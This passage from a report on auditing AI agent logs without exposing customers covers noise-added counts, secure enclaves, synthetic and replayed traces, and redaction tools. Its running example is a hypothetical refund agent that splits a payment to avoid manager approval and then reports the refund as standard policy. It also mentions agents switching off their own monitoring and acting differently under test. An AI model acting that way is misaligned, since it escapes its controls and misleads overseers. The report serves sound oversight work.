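Accurate totals can expose someone even if none of the descriptions contain identifying details. Suppose an overseer asks the lamp shop how many refunds last quarter involved the agent reading a message about a hospital stay, and the answer is 41. A second question leaves out customers on Dana's street, and the answer is 40. Both totals would pass a minimum group size of 20. But if Dana is the only person on her street who had a refund, anyone who knows this can subtract one total from the other and learn that her trace includes a message about a hospital stay.

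Withholding small numbers doesn't always hide them, because a reader may be able to work them out from the other figures. Anthropic gives the example of a group of 100 conversations in which 70% of users showed low frustration and 29% medium. The one remaining user must have shown high frustration, even if the tool withheld that figure. Anthropic treats this as a harm only if it leads to one of the disclosures in its threat model.

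An attacker who can add fake records can also use an exact percentile to learn someone's secret. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Alice belongs to either one group or two, and belonging to two would embarrass her. The attacker adds 82 fake people who belong to one group and 17 who belong to two. When all 100 values are sorted from lowest to highest, the 83rd equals Alice's, so an exact 83rd percentile reveals how many groups she belongs to.

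With enough summary statistics, someone can rebuild whole records. For example, a city block might have three residents with an average age of 30 and a median age of 24, two of them men with an average age of 22. The three ages add up to 90 and the men's to 44, so the woman is 46. Since she is the oldest, the median must be the older man's age, which makes the men 24 and 20.

Researchers at the US Census Bureau, led by its chief scientist John Abowd, identified people from the published results of the 2010 census. The Bureau had published more than 150 billion statistics about 309 million people, and many of the statistics covered a single block. The researchers used some of these statistics to reconstruct each resident's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity, then matched the results to commercial databases that contained names. They confirmed 52 million of the matches, or 17% of the population,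 against the Bureau's confidential records.

Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper of the University of Minnesota objected in 2022 that the Bureau had not compared its results with guesswork. Any large block is likely to include, say, a 35-year-old woman, so a made-up record of one will often match a real person. In their simulation, chance accounted for most of the matches the Bureau had reported. They also argued that an outsider without the confidential records couldn't tell which matches were right.

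The Bureau's later work answers much of this criticism. Abowd and colleagues showed that an outsider could verify, from the published tables alone, that the reconstruction was perfect in 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people. In those blocks, the outsider could also infer with 95% accuracy the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million people who differed from most of their neighbours, and for whom a guess based on the neighbours would have been wrong. A few dozen totals from an agent audit carry much less risk than the Bureau's 150 billion, but a company that breaks its totals down by customer, day and tool will soon publish a great many.

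### Adding noise to the totals

The Bureau protected the 2020 census with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a published result can depend on one record. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition:

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

M is the randomized procedure that produces the answer. The datasets x and x′ differ only in that one has an extra record, and E is any set of possible answers. Smaller values of the privacy parameter ε (epsilon) give stronger protection. δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure and can be zero.

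If ε is 0.5 and δ is zero, no answer can be more than 1.65 times as likely with Dana's trace in the data as without it, because e^0.5 is about 1.65. An answer could raise a reader's estimate of the chance that her trace is in the data from 10% to about 15% at most. The guarantee holds whatever else the reader knows, so nobody has to predict which voter list or film website someone might use for matching.

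The Laplace mechanism is the usual way to meet the definition for a count. If one record can change the count by at most one, the mechanism adds a random number z with probability density (ε/2) × e^(−ε|z|). This number can be positive or negative, and values near zero are the most likely. Its standard deviation is √2/ε.

Suppose that a company's agents switched off their own monitoring in 3 traces, and the company publishes the count with ε set to 0.5. The noise has a standard deviation of √2/0.5, or about 2.8, which is almost as large as the count itself. The noise is the same size whatever the true count:

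| True count | Range of the published count, 95% of the time |
|---|---|
| 0 | −6 to 6 |
| 3 | −3 to 9 |
| 300 | 294 to 306 |
| 30,000 | 29,994 to 30,006 |

An overseer who receives a 3 can't tell whether there were three incidents or none. Even under the best rule, which treats any answer above 1.5 as three incidents and any answer below it as none, the overseer would be wrong 24% of the time whether the true count was three or zero. Lowering the chance of error to 5% each way would require about ten incidents. To detect a single incident that reliably, the company would have to raise ε to about 4.6, and the presence of one record could then make an answer 100 times as likely. A better formula for the noise would not remove the conflict, because a single incident is a single record and the method is designed to hide single records.

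The noise prevents the subtraction that exposed Dana, because a difference of one between two totals could now come from the noise itself. An overseer could still recover the true count by asking the same question many times and averaging the answers, so the company has to track the total ε used. Each answer adds to that total, so ten answers at 0.5 use 5. The company sets a limit, called the privacy budget, and stops answering when the total reaches it. An auditor should settle who sets the budget before the audit begins, since a company could otherwise end an awkward inquiry by declaring the budget used up.

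The definition also protects only one record at a time. If four of the traces are Dana's, an ε of 0.5 for each trace adds up to 2 for her. A programmer with hundreds of agent sessions would have very little protection unless the company treats all of one person's sessions as a single record and adds more noise.

### Google's noisy summaries

Adding noise to a written description is harder than adding it to a number. Urania, the Google system that Liu and colleagues designed, handles this by keeping the conversations away from the model that writes the description. It groups similar conversations with a noisy method and skips groups whose noisy size is too small. For each sampled conversation, a model picks up to five words from a fixed list. The system adds noise to the word counts, and a model writes the description using only the most common words. A message planted in one conversation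 can add at most a few listed words to the counts.

Liu and colleagues tested this on public chatbot conversations. As they tightened the privacy settings, the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300, and the share of topics that the descriptions covered fell from 72% to 8%, compared with 91% without any noise. Even their strictest setting had a total ε of at least 4, which is much looser than the 0.5 in the example above. They could not tell which topics had disappeared, and neither could an overseer.

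Even weak privacy settings may stop some attacks. When Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on Urania with ε at 25, its proportion of correct answers fell from 100% to 48% with Claude models. An ε of 25 allows one record to make an answer 72 billion times as likely, so it formally guarantees almost no privacy. The noise still helped because it put random illnesses into the descriptions.

In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) used Urania to study how people make and edit images with Google's Gemini. They could keep the total ε to 0.04 or less, a very strict limit, because they asked broad questions about a random sample of 2.1 million conversations. Nobody looked at a user's images or prompts, and the researchers dropped groups of fewer than 50 conversations. They found, for example, that users asked for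 pictures with people in them in nearly 80% of conversations about social media trends. However, measures such as prompt length were too noisy to compare precisely across categories.

Other researchers are trying to preserve more detail. *SHIP* (2026) compares several methods with the same kind of guarantee and notes that most existing work counts each attribute separately. But an overseer often needs two facts about the same trace, such as a split payment and a missing manager. For now, it is safest to ask about both in one yes-or-no question.

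### Running the auditor's own code

In all these arrangements the company runs the analysis, and the overseer has to trust that it answered the agreed question using the agreed data. Secure hardware can remove some of that need for trust. A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer whose memory stays encrypted, so even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip also issues a signed certificate identifying the program inside. An auditor and a company can inspect a program together, run it in an enclave, and check afterwards that nothing else accessed the data.

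Cheu and colleagues describe a system of this kind that Google already uses. A user's device encrypts its data and uploads it with a list of the programs that may process it. A key service, itself in an enclave, unlocks the data only for those programs. Their code is public, so outsiders can check what they do without Google's help. Google has used the system to find out what people record with its Recorder app. A language model in the enclave sorts each transcript by topic, and only totals with added noise leave the enclave.

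An overseer could have agent traces sorted in the same way, but enclaves have weaknesses. Cheu and colleagues have not yet solved the problem of side channels, which are clues such as how long a program takes or which parts of memory it uses. *Attestable Audits* (2025) warns of direct attacks on the hardware and limits on the size of model an enclave can run. An enclave also can't show that the company loaded every trace.

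OpenMined, a non-profit, makes free software called PySyft that lets an outside researcher's code run on a company's data, with or without an enclave. The researcher receives mock data with the same structure as the real data, writes a program and sends it to the company. The company reviews the program, runs it and returns the result.

In 2023 OpenMined tried this with the Christchurch Call, an alliance of governments and technology companies formed after the 2019 mosque shootings in New Zealand. According to *OpenMined*, a case study on the British government's website, four outside researchers queried logs from the systems that recommend content on LinkedIn and the video site Dailymotion. OpenDP reports that LinkedIn's dataset had about 70 million rows. The results contained noise, and each company set its own privacy budget. The researchers found that Dailymotion's system did not disproportionately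 promote highly suggestive videos.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) concludes from such pilots that companies can no longer use privacy as a conclusive excuse for refusing access. That goes too far for agent logs, because Dailymotion's data was a table of videos and scores, which is much easier to analyse without seeing it than a trace full of emails. Beers and Toner also point out that the companies could reject any question, and they want legislation requiring companies to answer important ones.

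OpenMined's later pilots tested models rather than logs, but they show that an overseer can also keep its questions secret. In 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute and Anthropic rehearsed the process with GPT-2, an old public model, and a public set of biology questions. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes the test, which ran in an enclave on an Nvidia H100 chip and took less than two hours once everything was loaded.

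In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced the first such test with real secrets on both sides. The auditing organisation AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the tests. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that the evaluators could not see the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and Google could not see the prompts. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

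Secret questions would be useful in a log audit, because a company that knew how an auditor detects split refunds could adjust its agent to avoid detection. But a program the company can't read might also copy out customers' names. The 2024 rehearsal struck a good compromise by letting Anthropic read the evaluation code but not the questions it used. For logs, the enclave should also limit the output to counts.

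### Looking for rare events

Noise and minimum group sizes work well for common behaviour but can hide rare behaviour. If agents split 300 of 12,000 refunds, an error of six hardly matters, and the group is large enough to report. If they split only three, the noise hides them, and a minimum group size of 50 keeps them out of the report. An overseer should therefore ask what the minimum was and read a missing group as "between 0 and 49".

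The most serious incidents are often the rarest, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and can't prove that a behaviour is absent. When Anthropic looks for abuse on its own platform, it switches off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and lets a small number of authorised staff trace the results back to accounts. Anthropic found a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines this way. An investigator looking for dangerous agents also needs exact results.

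A company can meet that need by giving the exact count, even if it is one, to a vetted investigator bound by a confidentiality agreement. It can add noise only to the count it publishes. The investigator can then ask for the traces behind the exact count.

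## Using synthetic logs

Synthetic logs, the third level of access, are artificial traces that resemble real ones. An overseer can read them, search them and write software for them without seeing any real customer's data, but can't easily tell whether a finding from them also holds for the real logs. The US Census Bureau has faced this problem since 2003, when it created the first version of a synthetic file about people's earnings.

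### The Census Bureau's synthetic files

The SIPP Synthetic Beta is a synthetic version of a confidential file on about 783,000 people. The file links a household survey, the Survey of Income and Program Participation (SIPP), to tax and benefit records. Census Bureau staff fitted a statistical model to each variable in turn and replaced every real value with a random draw from the model.

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Synthetic Longitudinal Business Database* contains 21 million artificial records of shops, factories and other establishments from 1976 to 2000. *Towards Unrestricted Public Use Business Microdata* explains that statistical agencies in most countries don't release real records of this kind because the risk to the businesses is too great. The artificial records would be of little use to Nora Beck, the economist studying online selling, because they end before most shops had a website.

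The Bureau offers a service it calls validation. A researcher writes a program, tries it on the synthetic file, and sends it to the Bureau. Staff run it on the real records, check that the output doesn't expose anyone, and return the results.

*A Penny Synthesized Is a Penny Earned?* (Stanley and Totty, 2024) compares the same analyses run on the real and synthetic versions of the SIPP file. The median gap between the synthetic and real results was 8% for descriptive statistics such as averages and 24% for regressions and similar models. Their later chapter, *Synthetic Data and Social Science Research*, compares the conclusions a researcher would have drawn from each version for 94 of the model results. The synthetic file led to the same conclusion in 59 cases, missed a real relationship in 31, produced a false one in two, and reversed a real one in two.

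The synthetic file did worst on analyses of change over time within a single person's record and on analyses that added outside data after the file was finished. The first weakness probably arose because the Bureau had modelled the level of earnings each year and not the change between years. In the second kind of analysis, the real relationships almost vanished. Investigators often want to know what an agent did after a step failed, or whether its trace agrees with the payment service's records, and synthetic logs could easily get both wrong.

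Stanley and Totty, who work at the Bureau, consider these figures a minimum for what synthetic data can achieve, because the methods have improved since 2003. That is reasonable for tables, but a trace is much harder to imitate because each tool result has to fit the call before it.

### What became of the validation service

*Using containers for analysis validation at scale* (Vilhuber, 2024) describes the server at Cornell University that hosted both files until 2022. About 300 people registered, but almost none of the published articles used results from the synthetic data. Some researchers used it to prepare their analysis while they waited for permission to see the real records. Vilhuber, who helped to run the server, calls the synthetic data "good enough data" for developing a model.

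Validation took a lot of staff time. Programs that had worked on the synthetic file often failed on the real one, because researchers had typed in intermediate results or left out required software. Early requests took less than ten weeks, but new privacy rules at the Bureau later made the wait much longer.

The U.S. Census Bureau set up a new process for the SIPP file in July 2024. According to the Bureau's *Synthetic SIPP Data*, a simple request can take as little as seven business days, though the Bureau promises no deadline. It strongly urges researchers not to publish results from the synthetic file without validation. The business file is still labelled experimental, and the Bureau's *Analytic Validity* warns that it has not been fully validated.

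PySyft works much the same way with mock data, and an AI company could offer auditors such a service for its traces. To avoid the Bureau's trouble with broken code, the company should use containers, as Vilhuber recommends. A container packages a program with all the software it needs so that it runs the same way on any computer. Someone would still have to check the output, which Vilhuber expects to be the main bottleneck.

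### Ways to make an artificial trace

*How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls it a "common and dangerous misconception" that synthetic data is private by nature. A generator that has learned from real records can repeat parts of them. The risk therefore depends on whether and how the company uses its real traces.

**Prompting with a description.** The company describes a lamp shop, its refund rule and a few invented customers, and never shows the model a real trace. It can then run an actual agent on invented tasks, or have a model write the whole trace, including the tool results. *Understanding by Reconstruction* (2026) compares the two approaches. Running an agent gives authentic results but takes more work to set up. Having a model write the results takes less work, but it gets some wrong. It might show the payment service accepting a refund that the real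 service would reject.

Models can now generate even the screens an agent sees. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026) paired a phone-operating agent with an image generator that drew each screen in turn, producing runs in chat and shopping apps with no real private information. The paper notes that the data would need more cleaning before anyone trained a model on it.

**Rewriting real traces.** A model receives Dana's trace and writes a similar one about someone else. This keeps more of the original events but can also keep private details. *Controlled Generation for Private Synthetic Text* (2025) measures these leaks in three ways: the share of texts that contain private information, the share of all private identifiers, such as names, that appear in the output, and the overlap in wording with the original. The measures can disagree. If one rewritten trace in 1,000 includes the shop's full customer list,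 only 0.1% of the texts contain private information, but every customer's name is exposed. A trace could also score low on all three measures and still retell Dana's hospital stay in new words under a new name.

The company can train a model on its real traces under **differential privacy**, which adds noise during training. Ponomareva and colleagues find that this method produces the best synthetic text when the company has enough data and computing power.

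**Selecting by private votes.** A method called Private Evolution needs no training on real traces. *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026) describes the procedure, which for refund logs would work like this:

1. A model writes a batch of refund traces from a general prompt.
2. Software compares each real trace with the batch and gives one vote to the artificial trace most like it.
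3. The software adds random noise to the vote totals.
4. The company keeps the artificial traces with the most votes, and the model writes variations on them.
5. The variations go through another vote, and the cycle repeats.

The model that writes the synthetic traces learns about the real ones only through noisy vote totals. But voting can only choose among the traces the model has written. *MAPLE* (2026) points out that the method struggles when most of the real data is unlike the first batch of synthetic traces. A company whose agents use unusual internal tools may well have this problem.

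### How much do the private methods leak?

*Canaries in the Bank* (Aketi, Ullah and Gade, 2026) tests Private Evolution on restaurant and shop reviews and on tweets. In the simulated attack, a server operator already knows one user's records and wants to find out whether that user took part. The operator replaces about 1% of the synthetic texts with ones chosen to attract that user's votes, then checks whether those texts do unusually well.

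The guarantee in this test had an ε of 1.695, which allows one user's presence to make a result up to about 5.4 times as likely. The best attack demonstrated a factor of about 2 with ordinary text and about 3 when the user's records were random strings of characters, so attackers learned less than the guarantee permits. The random strings presumably revealed more because nobody else's records resemble them. Agent traces contain many such strings, including keys and session numbers, so a company should remove these before the vote.

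Published quality scores for synthetic data can be too high because researchers usually test generators on public datasets, which the underlying model may have seen in its original training. In *SynBench* (2025), synthetic data was up to 3.4% more useful for training a classifier when the model had seen more of the supposedly private samples. A company's traces are not public, so a generator may do slightly worse on them than its scores suggest.

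### Is synthetic data safer than older anonymisation?

*Synthetic Data* (Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso, 2020) compared synthetic data with a traditional method based on the practice of England's National Health Service. That method groups detailed values, removes rare categories, caps extreme numbers and ensures that at least ten people share each combination of selected traits.

The researchers took hospital records from Texas and tested whether an attacker could tell from the synthetic data if a particular patient was in the original data. They scored each patient's protection from 0 (no better than publishing the real records) to 1 (the attacker learned nothing). Randomly chosen patients scored close to 1. Of five patients with unusual records, such as very high bills, four averaged below 0.8 in one of the attacks with each of three ordinary generators. With one generator, a patient scored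 below 0.005.

Two generators with differential privacy did no better at first. With ε at 0.1, every patient should have scored above 0.89, but two of the five scored below 0.1. The software had read the highest and lowest values directly from the real data, a step the guarantee did not cover. After the researchers fixed this, most of the unusual patients had the promised protection.

Traditional anonymisation also left three of the five exposed, but one of the ordinary generators protected those three better. Stadler and colleagues still concluded that synthetic data offers no better balance of privacy and usefulness, because it lost more of the information analysts wanted. They also found its losses harder to predict. For example, the average accommodation charge was about $10,000 in the real samples but over $200,000 in the output of the generator that had protected the three better.

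Sarmin, Sarkar and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Data*, object that the comparison was unfair. Stadler and colleagues had capped extreme values before the traditional anonymisation but not before generating synthetic data. The datasets without the target patient also contained no other patients with extreme values, so the attacker could succeed by noticing that someone had an enormous bill, without working out who. When Sarmin and colleagues added another extreme patient to those datasets, the attack could not reliably detect any of the five in the synthetic data.

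They also capped the extreme values for every method and repeated the accuracy test, in which a program learns from the released records to predict a patient's risk of dying. The ranking changed:

| Method | Accuracy, Stadler and colleagues | Accuracy, Sarmin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional anonymisation | 70.5% | 65% |
| Ordinary generator (BayNet) | 68.0% | 72% |
| Differentially private generator (PrivBayes, ε = 10) | 62.0% | 65% |

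Sarmin and colleagues conclude that some but not all generators beat traditional anonymisation, and that at least one did on each of their three datasets. Their accuracy results support this, but their privacy results are harder to trust. In a second kind of attack, they report that the attacker had an advantage (correct detections minus false alarms) of 0.75 against PrivBayes with ε at 0.1. PrivBayes's privacy guarantee should limit this advantage to about 0.11, so either the software is still faulty or the test overstates the leak.

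The reply matters less for agent logs, because capping extreme values removes the cases an investigator is looking for. Stadler and colleagues also measured this loss. In the real data, adding one unusual patient changed the chance of a correct prediction by at least 30 percentage points for four of five similar patients. In the synthetic data, the change was at most 15 points, and at most 6 with differential privacy.

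### Good uses for synthetic logs

Synthetic logs are most useful before an audit starts. An auditor can build a program to detect split refunds and try it on 1,000 artificial traces, 50 of which contain a split refund. If the program finds 45 of them and raises 20 false alarms, the auditor knows roughly what to improve. The auditor should write some of those 50 traces and keep them secret, because the test will be too easy if the company plants only obvious cases.

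*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) applies a similar approach to software that works out which step caused an agent to fail. The researchers collected traces from set tasks, using a browser with no personal history. An agent also records details of the computer it runs on, so they still filtered out local file paths and possible personal identifiers, then inspected every trace by hand.

The company and the auditor can also use a synthetic export to agree on the format. If the company's software gives the two $90 payments different order numbers, the auditor will notice before the company shares any real data.

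Reviewers can practise removing private details from synthetic logs, and the company can check their work because it knows every detail they should find. Regulators and auditors can also practise their queries on these logs. Anthropic's partners practised on public conversations that turned out to be unlike Claude's. Synthetic logs modelled on a company's own traffic might be closer to its real logs.

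### What an artificial trace can't prove

A synthetic trace of a split refund doesn't show that any agent ever split a refund, because the generator may have produced it without a real case behind it. If a set of synthetic traces contains no split refunds, that isn't evidence of good behaviour either.

Suppose agents split 3 of 12,000 refunds. Even if a generator reproduced that rate exactly, a set of 1,000 synthetic traces would have a 78% chance of containing no split refunds. Real generators are likely to do worse. In Private Evolution, there would be only three votes from the three real cases, while 1,000 synthetic traces would get an average of 12 votes each. A split refund in the batch would probably get too few votes to be kept, even before the software added noise. If the batch had none, the three votes would go to ordinary refunds.

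The company can ask the generator for more failures but will get only the kinds that somebody thought to describe. An overseer should therefore never accept synthetic logs as evidence of how often agents misbehave.

### Replaying an incident with invented customers

A replay falls between a synthetic trace and the real one. The company runs the same agent again in the same situation, but with invented people. To replay the refund case, staff would set up the same model version, instructions and tools, with a test copy of the payment service that has the same security hole. Maya Ortiz, who wants $180 back for a broken kettle, would replace Dana, and the mailbox would hold invented emails from a neighbour.

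*How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (2026) used a similar set-up to study privacy. Its agents carried out tasks for invented users by calling working tools, so the recorded traces came from real software but described no real people.

Staff can repeat a replay, so they can use it to answer questions that they can't answer from the original trace. If the agent splits 30 of 100 refunds when no manager is online and 2 of 100 when one is, the manager's absence is probably part of the cause. Staff can then change the instructions and see whether the splitting stops. They need many runs, because an agent that splits none of 100 refunds could still have a true splitting rate of up to 3%. They would need about 12,000 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens in 3 of 12,000 runs.

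A replay shows what the agent can do, but it doesn't prove what the agent did to Dana. It may also fail to reproduce the incident if the developer has retired the model, or if staff left out the sentence that triggered the agent's behavior when they rewrote the emails. The agent may also behave differently if the invented data makes the situation look like a test. Someone who has read the original trace should therefore compare it with the replay. If the company has something to lose from the result, that person should not work there.

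Replays protect customers much better than they protect the developer, whose instructions and reasoning text appear in full. But anyone who knew Dana could still recognise her story under Maya's name, so staff have to change the events as well as the names, except for any events that might have caused the failure.

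## Preparing and testing a de-identified export

A de-identified export, the fourth level of access, suits an overseer who needs proof of what an agent did to a real customer but doesn't need to know who the customer was. A replay can't provide that proof. Careless editing of the export can both expose customers and hide what the agent did wrong.

### From raw trace to export

The work has eight steps:

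1. List every field in the trace and mark it "keep", "change" or "delete", depending on the overseer's question.
2. Remove passwords and keys.
3. Search the remaining text for names, contact details, account numbers and anything else that could point to a person or organisation.
4. Replace each of these with a pseudonym or a short summary.
5. Remove or generalise any trade secrets that the overseer doesn't need.
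6. Have someone attack the export by trying to identify the people in it.
7. Have someone else try to answer the overseer's question from it.
8. Send it to a named recipient, with a list of the kinds of changes and a date for deleting it.

For the lamp shop's refund, the result might look like this:

| Part of the trace | What the export contains |
|---|---|
| System prompt | A manager must approve refunds above limit L. (One unrelated rule withheld: business information) |
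| User request | Customer C1 asks for a refund on order O1. The amount is above L. |
| Mailbox search | The agent searches for O1 and finds two emails. (Text withheld: third party, health) |
| Chain of thought | The refund needs approval, no manager is online, and two refunds below L would each go through. |
| Payments | Two refunds on O1, each below L, together above L. (Key removed) |
| Final note | "Refund completed under standard policy" |
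| Metadata | Order of the steps, model version, month |

An auditor can see that the agent broke the rule, and why, without learning Dana's name or the $100 limit. The export still reveals the flaw in the payment service, so the shop should get that flaw fixed before sending the export. The export also leaves out the text of the emails, so the auditor can't tell whether they prompted the split.

### Passwords and keys

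Secret scanners search for strings in a known format, such as the keys that many companies issue with fixed opening characters. *NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for agent runs, scans its files this way, blanks out what it finds, and scans the result again. A second scan with the same rules won't find secrets that the first one missed. According to NovaFabric's documentation, these include ordinary passwords, some private keys, several cloud providers' keys, and the tokens that keep a user logged in.

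*NovaFabric*'s scanner misses JSON Web Tokens, a common type of login token. Mayoral-Vilches found a pasted credential in 1,059 security sessions, and 572 of those sessions contained a JSON Web Token.

The company can do better than a general scanner by searching for the exact keys it gave the agent. Before sharing the export, it should also revoke every key that appears in the trace, so that any copy left in the export is useless.

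### Tools for finding names

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | Rules look for fixed formats, such as email addresses | Misses most names and anything in an unusual format |
| Trained detector | A small model labels the words that look like personal details | Struggles with languages and formats it has rarely seen |
| Language-model redaction | A general-purpose model reads the text and picks out private details | Costs more and may alter the evidence |
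| Field deletion | Software drops whole fields, such as "customer name" | Loses evidence, and copies survive in free text |
| Pseudonyms | Software replaces each identifier with a consistent stand-in | Works only on identifiers that another method has found |

Many products combine these methods. Presidio, a widely used free tool formerly run by Microsoft, uses pattern rules and a trained model for names. It can replace what it finds with a hash, a blank or a numbered label. According to *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026), Presidio can't supply consistent, realistic stand-ins, so a company that wants those has to add its own software.

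Pattern rules do well on identifiers with a strict format. In *GLiNER Guard* (2026), they scored between 88% and 100% on nine such types, including email addresses and bank cards. Names, health and religion have no fixed format. Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *REDACT*, tested five detectors on 1,000 artificial records in 25 languages, which they had designed to include awkward cases. (The software company ServiceNow built this test. It has no connection with the similarly named *RedAct*, which protects know-how.)

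| Detector | Kind | Most sensitive details found | Overall score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | Mostly rules | 7% | 0.20 |
| GLiNER | Trained detector | 42% | 0.32 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | Trained detector | 57% | 0.51 |
| GPT-4.1 | Language model | 74% | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Language model | 77% | 0.64 |

F1 combines the share of details found with the share of flagged items that were correct, and a perfect score is 1. The most sensitive details included health information, criminal offences and dates of birth. Presidio found 2% of partial mentions, such as initials with a surname or the last four digits of a number, while Claude found 84%. A result of 77% is far from safe, though newer language models may well do better.

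Language models don't reliably report where in a text a detail appears. Vats and colleagues therefore had the models list the private strings and used ordinary software to locate them. A company preparing evidence should do the same and let the software make the replacements, because a model that rewrites the whole trace might change other text too.

*OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026) tested the detector of that name on 32 sets of text. The detector's average score was 0.78 for email addresses but only 0.40 for people's names, and it scored almost zero on names in Persian and Ukrainian text. In medical text, it found 82% of the labelled details, while the language model GPT-4o found 95%.

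Uppala also found that training on a little local data helps a lot. On German customer-support messages, the Privacy Filter scored 0.60 as supplied, while another detector scored 0.83 after training on 100 labelled examples. That detector needed about 500 examples to overtake the Privacy Filter on English text, and about 1,000 on medical text. A company could label a few hundred passages from its own traces in days, and it would need many of them for testing anyway.

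### Why accuracy figures disagree

Presidio's results vary widely between tests. *PIIBench* (2026) reports that Presidio found 13% of personal details and none of the 23 credit card numbers, although it has a rule for detecting them. It may have missed the card numbers because invented ones often fail the arithmetic check that real ones pass.

The tests also define personal details differently. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, relabelled two popular test sets under a single definition. In five categories of one set, they rejected 59 to 86% of the original labels, mostly because nothing in the text showed what the number was. In one sentence, a request for someone to bring their "YV9022888", the number had been labelled a passport number. In the other set they added many labels, nearly all for internet addresses of individual computers inside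 longer web links. Agent traces contain many web links, so a detector that treats each link as a single item could leave these addresses in the export.

Hsu and Berlin also point out that one test set counts personal details only if they belong to the text's author. Uppala used that set for the medical results, in which only 32% of the Privacy Filter's alarms were correct. Some of the alarms counted as false may have been real details about other people, and these would be correct in an agent trace, which has to protect Tom as well as Dana.

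A company therefore cannot predict from published scores how a detector will perform on its own traces. It has to measure that on a labelled sample of those traces, using its own list of what to remove.

Detectors that look only for identifiers will also miss sensitive facts, such as a hospital stay. *AgentPrivArena* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared filters on messages that agents sent while working. Without a filter, the agents leaked protected information in 46.8% of tasks. A filter that looked for personal identifiers reduced this to 26.5%, and one that judged whether each fact was appropriate for its recipient reduced it to 17.8%. The study tested live messages, but exports have the same problem, since the emails about Dana's lamp would still mention the hospital after her name was removed.

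### What 99% detection leaves behind

Suppose a set of traces contains 500 mentions of people, and a detector finds 99% of them. That leaves 500 × 0.01 = 5 mentions exposed on average. At 77% detection, an average of 115 would remain. If each miss is independent, a detector that finds 99% of mentions has a 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, chance of catching all 500. For a 95% chance of catching them all, it would have to find about 99.99% of mentions.

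A single missed identifier can undo all the other replacements. If the software changes Dana's name to "Customer 17" in 40 places but leaves "Hi Dana Reyes" at the top of one email, a reader can identify Customer 17 throughout the trace.

The company doesn't have to rely on detection alone. It can look up order O1 in its customer database and search the trace for that customer's name, email address, phone number and street. Once a detector finds Tom's name in one place, software can search for every other mention. These searches must also cover encoded text, because web links and email headers often contain addresses in a form that a plain search won't match.

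### The wrong-customer experiment

In November 2026, Xu and colleagues tested whether an export could hide customers' identities and still let someone fix an agent's error. They built three small data-processing workflows with invented customers and ran them 240 times, introducing a fault in 210 of the runs. They exported each run's trace in 15 ways.

A diagnostic program read each export and could change up to two settings in the workflow. The researchers reran the workflow with those changes and compared the output with the correct answer. A separate attack program searched each export for clues and tried to pick the right customer from a list of 32.

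In one run, the workflow should have written out 64 records belonging to customer A. A faulty filter selected customer B instead, so the output contained 16 of B's records.

| Export | What the diagnostic program could see | Output after its changes |
|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | A request for A and records for B | 64 of A's records |
| Pattern redaction | Blanks in place of both customers | 16 of B's records |
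| Field deletion | No customer fields | 16 of B's records |
| Comparison facts | None of the records belong to the requested customer | 64 of A's records |
| Run-specific pseudonyms | One code in the request and a different code in the records | 64 of A's records |

A comparison fact is the answer to a question the exporter has already checked against the real identities, such as "Do these records belong to the requested customer?" A run-specific pseudonym changes between runs but stays the same within each one, so the program can make the comparison itself. The blanks were useless for this because a blank for customer A looks the same as a blank for customer B.

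Pattern redaction and field deletion didn't protect A either. Both left A's encoded email address in a notification, and the attack program decoded it. Pattern redaction even made A easier to pick out than in the raw trace, because it removed other customers' details that could be confused with A's.

The full results show the same problem. "Identified" means the right customer alone had the highest score, and "exposed" means the customer's full email address or account number was recoverable.

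| Export | Correct output (of 210 faulty runs) | Customer identified (of 240) | Customer exposed (of 240) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | 210 | 65 | 240 |
| Pattern redaction | 140 | 225 | 163 |
| Field deletion | 140 | 221 | 226 |
| Scrubadub (a free redaction tool) | 210 | 153 | 240 |
| Presidio | 184 | 202 | 235 |
| Metadata only | 115 | 0 | 0 |
| Comparison facts | 210 | 0 | 0 |
| Run-specific pseudonyms | 210 | 0 | 0 |

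The raw trace exposed the requested customer every time, so its figure of 65 doesn't mean it is private. It often exposed other customers too, so the attack program couldn't identify which one the request was about. The figures for correct output are slightly inflated, because 20 of the faulty runs produced the right answer without any repair.

Xu and colleagues then wrote a second diagnostic program that worked differently, and set the pass mark before testing it. Across 42 new faulty runs, an export could lose at most two successes compared with the raw trace. Run-specific pseudonyms lost none, while comparison facts lost three, one too many to pass. In two of those cases, the exporter had left out a setting that the program needed. In the third, an irrelevant fact about payment totals left the program with two equally good plans, so it did nothing. Comparison facts include only what the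 exporter thought to include, so they are a poor choice when nobody yet knows what went wrong.

In one of the three workflows, pseudonyms made it easier to tell that two traces came from the same customer and data. An attack program ranked a matching pair above a non-matching pair 96% of the time with pseudonyms, compared with 66% with comparison facts. When each customer kept the same pseudonym in every run, the figure was 100% in all three workflows. An overseer who needs to know whether an agent repeatedly mistreated one customer has to accept that risk, because run-specific pseudonyms would hide the pattern.

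### Counts can identify people too

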